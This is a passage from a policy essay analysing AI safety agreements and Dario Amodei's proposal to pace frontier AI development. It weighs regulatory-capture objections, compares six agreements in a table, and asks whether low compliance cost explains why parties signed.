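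Häggström also has a moral objection. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts the second point without arguing for it. A few months' delay will seem valuable to someone who thinks good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small, but not to a pessimist who thinks safety needs many years.

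### The objection that they serve incumbents

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can more easily afford mandatory tests and evaluators. If these cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Other Anthropic positions would also help it against its rivals. Amodei supports three bills that would restrict China's access to chips, and Willison notes that Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which rivals can use to build cheaper models from Anthropic's.

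But parts of the outline would hurt a leading company. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as it does in Anthropic's version, companies further behind could use their newest models immediately and catch up. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted a comfortable regulator would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

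The objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere pessimist can still propose rules that happen to favour their own company. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from the expensive duties unless their models reached a set level of capability.

### Which of the three designs appear

| Agreement or proposal | If-then obligation | Time limit or review | Side payment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
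| Seoul commitments | Yes, but each company sets its own trigger | Deadline for publishing a framework | None | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None, but the tools would make one possible | None | None | None |
| US–China channel | An incident prompts talks, not limits | One dialogue scheduled | None for AI | None |
| White House Accord | Problems require fixes, not a pause | Regular meetings on standards | None | None |
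| Amodei's outline | The government can block dangerous models | Wait of 60 to 90 days | None | Legal force, if Congress passes it |
| Anthropic's own measures | None | 14-day wait, delay of at least six weeks | None | None |

None of the six agreements includes side payments, and none requires an optimist to give up enough to need one. Only Amodei's outline, which nobody has signed, includes a trigger that outsiders control and that leads to a pause.

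### Whether low cost explains the agreements

The parties may have agreed on process and information because these required them to give up little. The worked example predicts this, since an optimist will accept a measure that halves the risk only if it means giving up less than 5 units. The agreements fit this explanation, because parties with opposed views accepted audits, reports and talks, but no shared limit on development. The accord probably required especially little of Anthropic, which had already promised to let outside evaluators in.

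The small burden of signing can't be the whole explanation, however. Signing the letter would have required almost nothing of xAI's employees, but few if any did. Musk did sign the accord, which asks xAI to pay for auditors and set up a board committee. One difference is that the letter says AI progress may outrun human control, while the accord gives no opinion on this. Sceptics may find it easier to accept a small duty than a statement they disagree with. The comparison is imperfect because the president was asking for Musk's signature, and nobody was putting similar pressure on xAI's staff.

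The companies also had something to gain from the accord besides safety. Huang said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", and trust helps to sell AI. Signing may also delay stricter rules. Suppose an optimist would lose 100 units under a strict law and 1 unit under the accord. Signing would be worthwhile for the optimist if it lowered the chance of the law by more than one percentage point. The accord could then leave the pessimist, who wants the law, worse off.

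Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Fear of a law, or simply the small burden involved, explains this better than optimists' expectation that the results will prove them right. That expectation may also lead optimists to welcome information, but they would then want everyone to see the results.

Providing information can also burden a company. Evaluators with an employee's access learn valuable secrets, and their findings may lead a government to restrict the company. Debate in Congress over proposals like Amodei's could better test whether support for a measure depends on how much it burdens companies. His first three principles mostly produce information, and the last two slow development. If the burden is what matters, lawmakers and companies that think the risk is small should accept the first three and try to remove the last two. If they oppose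 the evaluators as strongly as they oppose slowing development, they probably expect the information to be a large burden too.
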